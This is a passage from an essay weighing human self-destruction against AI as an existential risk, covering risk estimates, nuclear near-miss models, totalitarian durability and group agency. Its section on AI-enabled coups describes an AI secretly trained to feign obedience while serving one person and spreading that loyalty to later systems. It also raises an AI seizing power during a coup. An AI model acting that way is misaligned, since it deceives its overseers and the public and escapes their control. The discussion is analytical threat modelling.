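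The boundary of the AI row is also unclear. Aird's essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that Ord never defines "unaligned AI" exactly. Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes control for itself, but he also mentions people deliberately misusing very powerful systems, and it is unclear whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes such misuse. An obedient AI that helps a dictator take over the world belongs on the human side of the comparison. If between a fifteenth and a sixth of Ord's AI risk were of this kind, moving it to the human side would make the human risk the larger of the two.

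Human conflict also makes other dangers worse. Ord guesses that existential risk this century would fall by about a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points, if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. That is seventeen times his estimate for nuclear war. Some of this risk is presumably counted under AI, since states that fear a war have more reason to rush out AI systems they don't understand. A table that lists each catastrophe under its final cause doesn't show how much conflict contributes.

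### The forecasting tournament

Two years after Ord's individual attempt, the Forecasting Research Institute made a more systematic one. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. They made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. Few people changed their minds, even though the institute offered money for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

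These were the median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100. The experts' figure for each cause comes from specialists in that cause. Their figure for engineered pathogens appears in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts to weigh the benefits of science against its dangers.

| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts |
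|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% |

Both groups considered AI the most likely of the three causes, and the superforecasters rated it about five times as likely as nuclear war. But AI makes up only about half of the experts' total for all causes, and rather less than half of the superforecasters'. These shares are rough, because medians for separate questions need not add up. They are close to the tie in Ord's figures.

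The gap between the groups may partly reflect who took part. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Those who stayed through months of argument about the end of the world may take the idea more seriously than their colleagues do.

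The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by September 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and experts at 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

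The other results don't support the conclusion that the experts are also right about extinction. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, the experts more so, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Neither the typical expert nor the typical superforecaster was more accurate than a simple forecast that nothing would change. Most importantly, the people who did best on the short-run questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the people who did worst.

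The misses do matter for the first of Ord's two factors, the chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity. If that chance is 90 per cent rather than 50, the same multiplication gives a risk of 18 per cent from AI, about twice that from all other human dangers. But someone might reasonably raise or lower the second factor too, and doing well at a mathematics contest is not much evidence about whether an AI would take over.

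### Surveys of experts

The oldest survey covering the whole field was taken informally at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in 2008. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent. By cause, the median estimates were 5 per cent for superintelligent AI, 5 per cent for weapons made by molecular nanotechnology, 4 per cent for all wars and 2 per cent for engineered pandemics. The human dangers added up to about twice the figure for AI, but nearly half of that total came from nanotechnology, which hasn't become the threat many people then expected.

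Larger surveys have mostly asked about AI alone. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or something equally bad. In a February 2026 survey, attendees at a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the mean 34. They were leading figures in AI safety and related fields who had chosen their careers because they thought the danger was large, so high estimates are unsurprising. The estimates also cover every cause, so they don't show how the attendees would rank AI against other risks.

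### Estimating nuclear war from near misses

For nuclear war there is another method, because history contains false alarms and crises that might have led to one. Alfano (2026), in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, uses it to ask whether nuclear war could explain why astronomers see no other civilisations. The yearly rate of nuclear war, $\lambda$, is

$$\lambda=\frac{N}{\alpha T}\times p,$$

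where $N$ is the number of known near misses in $T$ years, $\alpha$ is the share of near misses that became known, and $p$ is the chance that a near miss turns into a nuclear war.

Alfano counts seven incidents in the 41 years from 1950 to 1991, among them the Cuban Missile Crisis and the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. In the middle scenario, half of all incidents are known and 1.1 per cent of incidents escalate:

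$$\lambda=\frac{7}{0.5\times 41}\times 0.011\approx 0.0038,$$

or about 1 in 270 a year. Multiplying by 100 would overstate the chance for a century, because it would count second and third wars. The chance of at least one war is

$$1-e^{-100\times 0.0038}\approx 31\%.$$

Calculated the same way, Alfano's optimistic scenario gives 11 per cent and the pessimistic one 79 per cent. These figures assume Cold War conditions. Alfano thinks the rate since 1991 has been three to ten times lower, which would bring the middle estimate to between 4 and 12 per cent a century. Ord's estimate of 5 per cent for a full-scale war falls within that range.

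The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because nobody has ever observed $p$. Alfano chose its values by judgement, with some help from earlier studies, and calls the results "prior-dominated", meaning that they mostly reflect the model's inputs. The historical record does little to correct them. The chance of the Cold War passing without a nuclear war was 95 per cent in the optimistic scenario, 86 per cent in the middle one and 53 per cent in the pessimistic one. The absence of a nuclear war would not be surprising in any of the three, so it doesn't show which scenario is right.

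The incidents also differ considerably. If the lower of Kennedy's odds for 1962, one in three, is right, that crisis alone carried more than twice the risk that the middle scenario allows for the entire Cold War. Kennedy may have exaggerated, or the scenario may be much too optimistic. Alfano's list also stops in 2020, before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its only incident after 1991 is from 1995, when Russian forces mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack. Finally, such lists can be compiled only if no incident ends badly enough to prevent it.

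Alfano concludes that the nuclear rate is probably far above that of natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts. But the natural limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated is for extinction, which a nuclear war might not cause. A fair comparison multiplies the chance of war by the chance that its effects are permanent. With Ord's figure of 2 per cent for the second, even a 31 per cent chance of war gives an existential risk of only 0.6 per cent. For nuclear war to match Ord's figure for AI with the same 31 per cent chance of war, about one nuclear war in three would have to end humanity's prospects for good.

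### Counting deaths

Many people who call humanity its own worst enemy are thinking of mass death, and do not much care whether a few million survivors could rebuild in a thousand years. The comparison between human self-destruction and AI changes a great deal if the threshold is more than a billion deaths instead of existential catastrophe.

Nuclear risk rises most. If Xia and colleagues are right about the soot, nearly every full-scale war would kill more than a billion people, and Ord's 0.1 per cent rises to something close to 5 per cent. If they are wrong and little soot reaches the stratosphere, the explosions in their worst case kill 360 million people, and the figure rises much less. The dispute over how cities burn therefore matters a great deal here, though it hardly affects the chance of extinction.

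The estimates for pandemics are also higher when the threshold is a billion deaths rather than extinction. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports that the respondents in 2008 gave engineered pandemics a 10 per cent chance of killing over a billion people by 2100, five times their estimate for extinction. They gave natural pandemics a 5 per cent chance, a hundred times their estimate for extinction.

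AI may not rise at all. A system that could kill a billion people in spite of all resistance could perhaps kill the rest, so the two outcomes are closer together than they are for a war or a disease. And an AI that took permanent control without killing anybody would count in Ord's table but not in this one. (AI could also kill very large numbers of people through accidents or in human hands, which pulls the other way.)

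As a rough illustration, suppose that nuclear war has a 5 per cent chance of killing a billion people, and that engineered pandemics are five times as likely to kill that many as to cause an existential catastrophe. On Ord's figures, the combined risk is about 21 per cent, twice the risk from AI. The thesis that humanity is its own main threat is much easier to defend on this measure.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. The median expert put the total risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and of extinction at 6 per cent. The median superforecaster put them at 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The superforecasters evidently thought that humanity would survive most such catastrophes.

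### How much weight the numbers can bear

Estimates of the same danger can differ by a factor of thousands. James Fodor, a critic of Ord, put the risk from unaligned AI over the next century at 0.05 per cent, one two-hundredth of Ord's estimate, and the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic at 0.0002 per cent. The AI researcher Buck Shlegeris put the risk from AI at 50 per cent. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, estimated that failing to align AI reduces the value of the future by about 10 per cent, but said "I made up 10%" and expected to give different numbers if asked again.

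They agree more on the order of the dangers. Ord, Fodor and both groups in the tournament put AI above engineered disease, and Ord and both groups put it above nuclear war. This is some evidence that AI is the largest single danger, but it is weaker than four independent rankings would be, because Aird warns that many of the estimators had read or talked to one another. The top ranking is also less reliable because, when several guesses contain large errors, the highest is likely to be an overestimate, and the errors are probably largest for AI.

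Estimates also depend on the answer format. When researchers connected with the tournament asked members of the public for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, the typical estimate of extinction risk fell roughly a millionfold. Experts should be less easily swayed because they have usually thought about the subject before. But an institute employee who discussed the result said its size had surprised the team, and nobody had tested how much smaller the effect is among experts.

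*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not use these forecasts. It seems right that they should not treat 10 per cent as a measurement. But a government that spends heavily on preventing nuclear war and nothing on AI is also acting on a view about which is more dangerous, and a number at least makes that view easy to criticise. Ord's multiplication, for instance, shows that anyone who thinks nuclear war is the greater existential risk must think superhuman AI is much less likely or much safer than Ord does, or that nuclear war is far more likely or far harder to recover from.

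More data may not settle the matter soon. Grace and Young know of no group that has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction. But that count would describe past systems, and the worry is about later ones. Humans have survived natural dangers for 200,000 years, which rules out the higher guesses about those risks, but no comparable evidence yet rules out either Fodor's or Shlegeris's figure for AI.

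## Could people permanently disempower one another without destroying themselves?

Ord's estimates include no separate figure for lasting dystopias, yet the wish to rule people is far more common than the wish to kill them all. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) describes a search by Kallenborn and Ackerman for groups with both the will and the means to destroy the world. They found none. Even Aum Shinrikyo may not have wanted to do so. Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the nerve gas attack and concluded that they expected others to start a nuclear war, and hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan.

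### What would make a tyranny existential

A tyranny threatens humanity's whole future only if it covers the world and nobody can ever end it. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in three years, but it ruled one small country, and a Vietnamese invasion removed it from power in 1979. A worldwide regime would have no neighbours to invade it, but it would still have to survive revolts, reformers and the deaths of its leaders.

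Permanent disempowerment would not have to be violent. A government that kept its subjects docile with drugs or genetic engineering might hardly need police, and the subjects might even be content. People with different values will disagree about how bad that would be, but the subjects and their descendants would still have lost control of their future.

### Why totalitarian regimes ended or softened

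The economist Bryan Caplan examined the "no way out" condition in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan calls a regime totalitarian if it tries to remake its people through an official ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the media and the economy, and authoritarian if it mostly wants to stay in power. The main totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million civilians, but none stayed totalitarian for very long. Caplan asks whether this was inherent in the system or a lucky accident.

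Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. Hitler had no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks he could have ruled for life if he had listened to his generals, who favoured a less aggressive foreign policy. The Soviet Union and China are more informative, because nobody conquered them.

After Stalin died in 1953, Nikita Khrushchev won the struggle to replace him, killed far fewer people and freed most of the slave labourers. The colleagues who later removed Khrushchev stopped the public discussion of Stalin's crimes but did not bring back mass murder. By 1985 few reliable veterans of the Stalin years were left to lead the country. The party chose Mikhail Gorbachev, aged 54, whose moderate reforms got out of control, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had collapsed. China changed faster. Within a few years of Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping had in effect privatised farming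 and let people resume fairly normal lives. The Communist Party kept power, so Caplan classes China since then as authoritarian.

Caplan argues that both systems changed because their new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the systems didn't work. He notes that Stalin and Mao were most secure while they were starving millions of people, and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good. On the economics site Econlib (2010), he wrote that Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power".

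Caplan thinks the leaders lost their faith mainly because they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials had the best chance of seeing this. A regime can shut itself off, but then it stops learning from others and falls behind, perhaps so far that foreign powers can remove it at little risk. If it stays open, the people who might lead it next come to doubt it.

The evidence is thin. Caplan admits that there are few cases, and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as only one. Stalin and Mao stayed in power, which shows that misery alone doesn't bring down a regime. It doesn't show that a succession of hard-liners could have lasted for centuries, since the party that could have excluded Gorbachev chose him. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, a later commentary on Orwell's *1984*, Caplan calls China "amazingly lucky"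 to have got Deng instead of a second Maoist fanatic. But he also says that later generations of dictators are generally a big improvement, because revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, which would mean that the softening after Mao was not just luck.

North Korea is a harder case for the theory. Since the state was founded in 1948, power has passed from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, and neither heir liberalised as Khrushchev or Deng did. The country is much poorer than South Korea, as Caplan would expect of a state that cuts itself off, but it has had nuclear weapons since 2006, so removing its government would be extremely dangerous. Caplan notes that Stalin got the bomb quickly by making it the Soviet economy's overriding priority. A backward country can apparently do the same, which weakens the argument that a closed regime must eventually fall to its neighbours.

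Still, Caplan allowed that isolation might preserve a regime for a few generations, and North Korea has had only three leaders. The country also depends heavily on trade with China, and tens of thousands of its people have escaped. One family has kept a severe tyranny going there for more than 75 years without advanced AI, but that doesn't show that anyone could do the same to the whole world.

### What would close the exits

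A simple calculation shows why succession matters so much. Let $q$ be the chance that a change of leader brings in someone who ends the system. If leaders rule for 25 years on average, a regime goes through about 40 changes in 1,000 years, and its chance of surviving them all is

$$(1-q)^{40}.$$

With $q$ at 10 per cent, this is about 1.5 per cent. To have an even chance of lasting, the regime would have to get $q$ below 1.7 per cent. If leaders ruled for 250 years instead, there would be only four changes, and even with $q$ at 10 per cent the regime would have a 66 per cent chance. (The real chances would vary from one succession to the next.)

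Caplan therefore counts longer lives for rulers among the changes he fears. He thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had been good enough. Some rulers are interested in living longer. The Al Habtoor Research Centre's *The Politics of Longevity* reports that a microphone at a Beijing parade in September 2025 picked up Vladimir Putin telling Xi Jinping that people might replace their organs repeatedly and perhaps become immortal. Xi replied that people might live to 150 by the end of the century. No existing treatment comes close to making either possible.

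Other technologies would lower $q$ itself. A party could use brain scans to find secret doubters before they reached the top, or genetic tests to exclude people inclined to think for themselves. Caplan considers ordinary surveillance much less important because it catches dissidents among the public, while the danger to the Soviet regime was always the private doubts of its own officials. After Stalin, the state kept public dissidents in check by jailing a few thousand people a year.

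The remaining ways out of totalitarian rule depend on there being an outside world, so a world government would remove them. Nobody could invade it, its officials would have no freer country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that its subjects would have nowhere to move to. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in *1984*, would be nearly as stable, although one of them might liberalise and make the others look bad.

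A reader of Caplan's 2005 Econlib preview of the chapter argued that a world state would also lack a foreign enemy, which dictators find very useful for justifying their powers. Orwell's three states need one another for this reason. This is a fair point, but a regime can also invent enemies at home, as Stalin often did.

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. If genetic screening for personality became cheap, his estimate would be 3 per cent if parents controlled the technology and 10 per cent if governments regulated it heavily.

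These numbers do not quite fit the rest of the chapter, where Caplan writes that over a few centuries world government "seems likely to gradually emerge". If "likely" means more than an even chance, the 25 per cent figure alone gives a total of more than 12 per cent. For the total to be 5 per cent, the chance of a world government has to be no more than about one in five.

Spread evenly over ten centuries, Caplan's 5 per cent is about 0.5 per cent a century, which is five times Ord's figure for nuclear war and a twentieth of his figure for AI. But Caplan saw little immediate prospect of a world government, so his estimate for this century would presumably be lower. A tyranny that ended after 1,000 years also might not be an existential catastrophe, if people then recovered.

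Caplan worries that fear of other disasters could produce the tyranny, because people who believe humanity is doomed may accept a world government to save it. By contrast, *The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that several leading theories of international relations predict a world system of governance, and that such a system would greatly reduce the risk of extinction. The two views are partly compatible, because by "governance" the paper means institutions and norms that settle disputes between great powers, which need not amount to a single government. Caplan's objection is strongest against an actual world government, especially one that no country could leave.

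A world tyranny might also be bad at preventing extinction. Officials who fear for their lives do not report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan grants that such regimes can respond very effectively to dangers they take seriously.

### Malevolent leaders

Caplan's remark about Gorbachev suggests that a leader's character matters a great deal. Althaus and Baumann (2020) develop this idea in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. By "malevolent" they mean people with very high levels of at least some of the traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for gain), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness and lack of guilt) and sadism. Such people often want power badly and have few scruples about how they get it.

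The evidence is mostly historical. Hitler, Mao and Stalin all seem to have had these traits, and all three were directly involved in some of the worst atrocities on record. Stalin, for example, gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did much less harm, so ideology can't be the whole explanation. Althaus and Baumann also cite a study of American presidents in which the more altruistic ones were less likely to use military force.

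The same history can be read in other ways. Violent and lawless times favour people willing to murder their rivals, so the conditions that produce atrocities may also produce malevolent leaders. Power may make people worse, and historians may look harder for cruelty in a leader who is known to have killed millions. Althaus and Baumann raise all these objections themselves, and accept that fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than individual personalities. They say the evidence is "fairly weak" that malevolent leaders raise wider risks, such as great-power war or a global totalitarian regime.

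The comparison with Khrushchev and Gorbachev is still the best part of the case, because it holds the ideology and much of the system constant.

Keeping such people out of power would be difficult. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler, and Churchill thought him a fool for it but believed he was right to trust Stalin. Althaus and Baumann want psychologists to develop tests that clever candidates cannot cheat. They also warn that rulers could label rebelliousness "antisocial" and use genetic selection to breed it out, which is very close to the screening Caplan fears.

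### Coups with the help of AI

Every ruler so far has needed other people to obey. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this need and let a handful of people, or even one person, seize a country. They describe three ways in which it might happen:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state or military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer to that person alone. When the order for a coup comes, nobody is in a position to refuse it.
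- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI company trains a system to seem obedient to its users and the law while serving that person's interests. If the system helps to build later ones, it can pass the loyalty on, and armies and ministries may adopt the results without knowing.
- **Exclusive access.** The leaders of an AI project keep the most capable systems for themselves. They then have the equivalent of an enormous staff of experts in strategy, hacking, weapons design and persuasion, none of whom will leak the plan.

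Heads of government are best placed to use the first method, while company executives could use the other two without holding public office. All three are forecasts, because they depend on AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials or top experts. No coup of this kind has taken place.

In 2008, Caplan rejected a similar possibility, raised by Nick Bostrom, that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the rest. He argued that modern communications would spread the discovery too quickly. The history of the atomic bomb supports him, since the American monopoly lasted only four years. But AI that speeds up research might turn a short lead into a large one. And an AI secretly loyal to a person or group could help them take power without a monopoly, if enough important institutions used it.

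### Whether lasting world tyranny is already possible

One argument that humans could already permanently disempower one another without AI is that the worst regimes needed little technology. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and the Kim family is still in power. According to Caplan, the existence of freer countries and the choices of a few successors stopped such regimes from lasting, and either might have been different. Ordinary politics could also merge countries into a world government, as it has partly merged much of Europe.

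The opposite view is that nobody has ever ruled the world, and that the means of making such rule permanent did not exist before AI. Rulers still die, and no brain scan can reliably identify people who secretly doubt the regime. Loyal AI systems might replace officials who could lose faith in the regime, and might keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after his death. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin who has obedient AI and a computer copy of his own mind, and so would never need a successor.

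The second answer has better support. The historical cases show that people could establish a brutal national tyranny and sustain it for generations, but making one global and permanent depends on inventions that nobody has made. An AI-enabled coup would not be enough either, because whoever seized one country would still have to overcome the others. If AI does make permanent tyranny possible, that is a reason to worry about AI, even if the tyrant is human.

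Such a tyrant might not keep control for long. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check during the coup. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup would give it an excellent opportunity to take power for itself.

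## Is humanity the agent, or are a few states and companies?

The claim that humanity is its own main threat assumes that humanity acts as a single agent. But hardly anyone alive has had a say over a nuclear weapon, and people who drive to work are not trying to change the climate. Blaming "humanity" may hide who does the damage and who could stop it. The comparison between humanity and a misaligned AI also depends on humanity being an agent, which it may not be.

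### What makes a group an agent

A group agent is an organised collective that forms goals and beliefs and acts on them as a unit. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for agency in their book *Group Agency* (2011). An agent has:

1. states that represent how things are,
2. states that represent how it wants things to be, and
3. the capacity to act on its surroundings when the two do not match.

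These conditions don't require feelings or a single brain. List and Pettit's example is a simple robot, and *Beyond Personhood* (2024) finds that a robot arm that has to move a bowl to a sink also meets them.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is more than shorthand for what the company's managers intend. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and many scholars of international relations treat states the same way. If researchers can't explain a group's behaviour without attributing beliefs and goals to it, List argues, they have a provisional reason to think it really has them, just as physicists have a reason to believe in gravity. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) calls List's account the most systematic recent account of collective agency. List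 also thinks people can act together without forming a group agent, as when workers go on strike and the agents are still the individual workers.

Four cases that matter for existential risk come out as follows.

| | Beliefs | Goals | Ability to act as a unit | Group agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Accounts and forecasts | Targets that the board sets | Staff carry out decisions | Yes |
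| State | Official statistics, intelligence reports | Laws and policies | Officials, police and soldiers carry out decisions | Yes |
| Market | Prices, which combine what many traders know | None of its own | None | No |
| Humanity | Some shared science | A few treaties and declarations | Very little | Not at present |

A market doesn't qualify as an agent, mainly because it has no goals. Economists predict prices from what buyers and sellers want, without assuming that the market itself wants anything. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, adds that a market may make everyone richer without any trader aiming at that, and that nothing in the market reflects on whether the result is good.

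Humanity doesn't qualify as an agent because it has no way of making decisions. In *Collective Responsibility and International Relations*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins requires that a group have its own decision procedure, that its members commit themselves to the results, and that they act to carry those results out. The test is easy to pass. Five friends at a beach pass it if they talk until they agree on lunch, even if each is trying to please the others and they end up with pizza that nobody wanted. States pass it more clearly. A teacher who doesn't believe in evolution may still teach it because the state has put it in the curriculum, and any explanation of the lesson would have to mention the state's decision. Collins thinks some intergovernmental bodies pass too, including the United Nations Security Council, where a permanent member can veto decisions but can't be sure of getting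 the one it prefers.

"Humanity" and "the international community" do not pass Collins's test, and Collins uses the 1995 Srebrenica massacre to show why this matters. In a report, the United Nations said that the international community as a whole must accept its share of responsibility. The Security Council and the UN Secretariat could bear responsibility under the test, but the international community could not, because it was not an agent. Blaming humanity for nuclear weapons has the same problem. It spreads the blame over billions of people who had no part in the decisions and draws attention away from the bodies that made them.

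### Humanity as an adolescent

Some writers treat humanity as an agent anyway, because they think the perspective is useful. In a 2020 essay for the World Economic Forum, Ord recommends thinking about risk from the point of view of the whole species, including the hundred billion people who came before us and everyone yet to be born. A typical species lasts about a million years and ours is about 200,000 years old, which would make it an adolescent. Ord thinks this fits because humanity is quickly growing stronger, is impulsive about risk, and has no guardian to keep it out of trouble.

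Ord concedes that humanity is "not a coherent agent", since people disagree and compete, but replies that this is true of all collective agents and that we still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. List agrees that disagreement among members doesn't prevent a group from being an agent. But Ord's reply misses the main difficulty, which is how the group settles a disagreement and acts on the result. A company has a board that can make the decision and staff who will carry it out, including many who argued against it. An adolescent can also decide to drive more slowly and then do it, but humanity has no comparable way to decide to build fewer bombs.

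The analogy can still help people notice faults such as impatience, which is partly what Ord wants from it. Sandberg tries to take it further. He defines a civilisation as a cohesive social structure that changes its environment in an organised way for reasons that persist over long periods. He argues that civilisations have characters, because they have pursued their goals differently. The ancient Greeks, for example, planned their colonies in advance, while the Chinese empire expanded mostly by absorbing and governing new territory.

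Sandberg then considers the objection that humanity has no choice about its course. Perhaps history follows laws whatever each person does, just as the pressure of a gas doesn't depend on what each molecule does. He replies that small events sometimes change the whole system. At Bretton Woods in 1944, for example, the delegates set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and made the dollar the world's reserve currency. Their agreement depended on who was there and on a fair amount of chance.

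This is a good answer to fatalism, but the agents at Bretton Woods were the delegates and their governments. Sandberg writes that humanity would have to control its actions through reflection and its own choices to be autonomous, and he calls its present capacity for this "questionable". States answer to no higher authority, so institutions that reflect on global problems have little control over them. These institutions do sometimes succeed, as when governments agreed under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Sandberg thinks humanity is slowly becoming more autonomous, and that AI could either help people coordinate or take control away from them. He and Collins seem to agree on most of the facts and to differ over how organised a group must be to count as an agent.

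### Harm that nobody intends

The danger could also come from the way agents interact, without any of them intending it. The English historian E. P. Thompson (1980), in *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization*, argued this about the Cold War. He thought the arms race was closer to a "messy inertia", while many of his fellow socialists blamed it on the aims of American imperialism. He did not think any rational plan explained why the two superpowers' combined stock of substantial nuclear weapons grew from 6,500 in 1960 to 14,200 in 1979, long after each could destroy the other.

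In Thompson's account, weapons programmes largely generate themselves. Scientists advertise what their work could do, managers want to test improvements, and the army, navy and air force compete for money. Planners start work on weapons decades ahead, whatever diplomats are doing. Britain spent £1,000 million on a missile programme called Chevaline, partly to give the scientists at the Aldermaston weapons laboratory something to do. Profit helps, but Thompson did not think it was necessary, since the Soviet Union built weapons just as steadily without private arms companies.

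Thompson called this condition "exterminism", meaning the features of a society's economy, politics and ideology that push it towards the extermination of multitudes, whether or not anyone wants that. A war might start by accident, but it would still result from years of deliberate preparation. He also thought that politicians were losing the power to decide, because missiles could arrive in about ten minutes. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, he noted, American naval commanders followed standing procedures and forced Soviet submarines to surface without the president's knowledge. The danger aboard B-59 therefore arose partly because the American state was not acting as a single agent.

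Thompson expected the superpowers to collide within two decades, though he said he hoped someone would refute him. He suggested that the arrival of American cruise missiles in Europe in 1983 might be a point of no return, but a treaty removed the missiles a few years later and the superpowers' arsenals shrank. The inertia carrying them towards war was evidently weaker than he thought. His account of how weapons programmes keep themselves going has held up better, as the present round of modernisation suggests.

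Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives a more general version of the structural view. He describes the present world order as "semi-anarchic", which means three things:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially when vital national interests are at stake.
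- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely while these conditions last. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. That is much less than an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true without supporting the strongest version of the thesis about humanity.

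In some of his cases, the danger doesn't depend on anyone having unusual motives. If a country could safely destroy its enemy by striking first, two governments that both wanted peace might still race to attack because each feared the other would. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, ordinary driving and farming could devastate civilisation, even though no single driver or farmer would make a noticeable difference.

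### Ten states and a risky programme

These are collective action problems, in which each party gains by an act that leaves all of them worse off when all do it. Suppose that each of ten states can start a risky weapons programme. The programme is worth 3 units to the state that runs it, but the added danger costs every state 1 unit, including that one. If $k$ other states are running programmes, a state can expect

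$$\text{with a programme: } 3-(k+1)=2-k \qquad\qquad \text{without one: } -k.$$

Having a programme is better by 2 units whatever the others do. A state that acts alone gains 2, and the other nine lose 1 each. But the same reasoning applies to all ten, and when they all act, each of them gets

$$3-10=-7.$$

Every state would have been better off if none had started, but no state can improve its position by stopping. None of them is stupid, malicious or mistaken about its own interests.

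A single agent that cared about all ten states would never start a programme, because each one would bring a gain of 3 and a total loss of 10. In this example, humanity's lack of a common decision procedure therefore leaves every state 7 units worse off. The states could avoid this loss without all merging. A bloc of four that took decisions together would not run any programmes, because it would lose 4 units from each and gain only 3. A treaty could also work, if the other states could detect a programme and impose a penalty of more than 2 units.

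Real states are less trapped than this, because they deal with one another for decades and can reward restraint or punish cheating. They also have to guess the costs. If Thompson is right, the deeper problem is that weapons laboratories and armed services pursue their own interests, so a state may run a programme that does it more harm than good. A treaty penalty would do little to deter such a state, because it was not calculating its own interest.

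### The case against a few institutions

Many people find the structural view too forgiving. Luke Kemp, who has also studied the risks of extreme climate change, made the opposing case in a 2021 BBC essay about "agents of doom". CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, quotes the essay's central claim that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power". Kemp develops the argument in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of how societies collapse, in which "Goliaths" are large societies built on domination. In an interview reported in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he describes today's agents of doom as large, psychopathic corporations and groups.

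Collins applies the word "psychopath" to groups in a more exact sense. A group's procedures may help it pursue its aims well but give members no way to raise a moral objection, just as a committee can refuse to discuss anything outside its remit. Decent people could run such a group and still produce terrible results. Kemp has not shown that most arms manufacturers or oil companies are like this, but that charge is more plausible than claiming that everyone who runs them is cruel.

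The researcher Florian Jehn, who posts as FJehn, collected figures in March 2026 to show how few institutions create the main dangers:

- The United States and Russia hold almost 90 per cent of nuclear weapons, and just 28 companies make and maintain the American ones. The president alone can order an American nuclear strike, and no adviser has to agree.
- About 100 producers account for most carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, the European Union and China account for more than half of all emissions to date, and six countries have 80 per cent of the remaining fossil fuel reserves.
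- Only a handful of companies build the most powerful AI models, because the computing power and electricity cost so much.

FJehn suggests that the United States military may contribute more to global risk than any other organization, because of its weapons, its emissions and its work on autonomous weapons. This argument leaves out the dangers the military may prevent. For example, some American allies might have built their own nuclear weapons without American protection.

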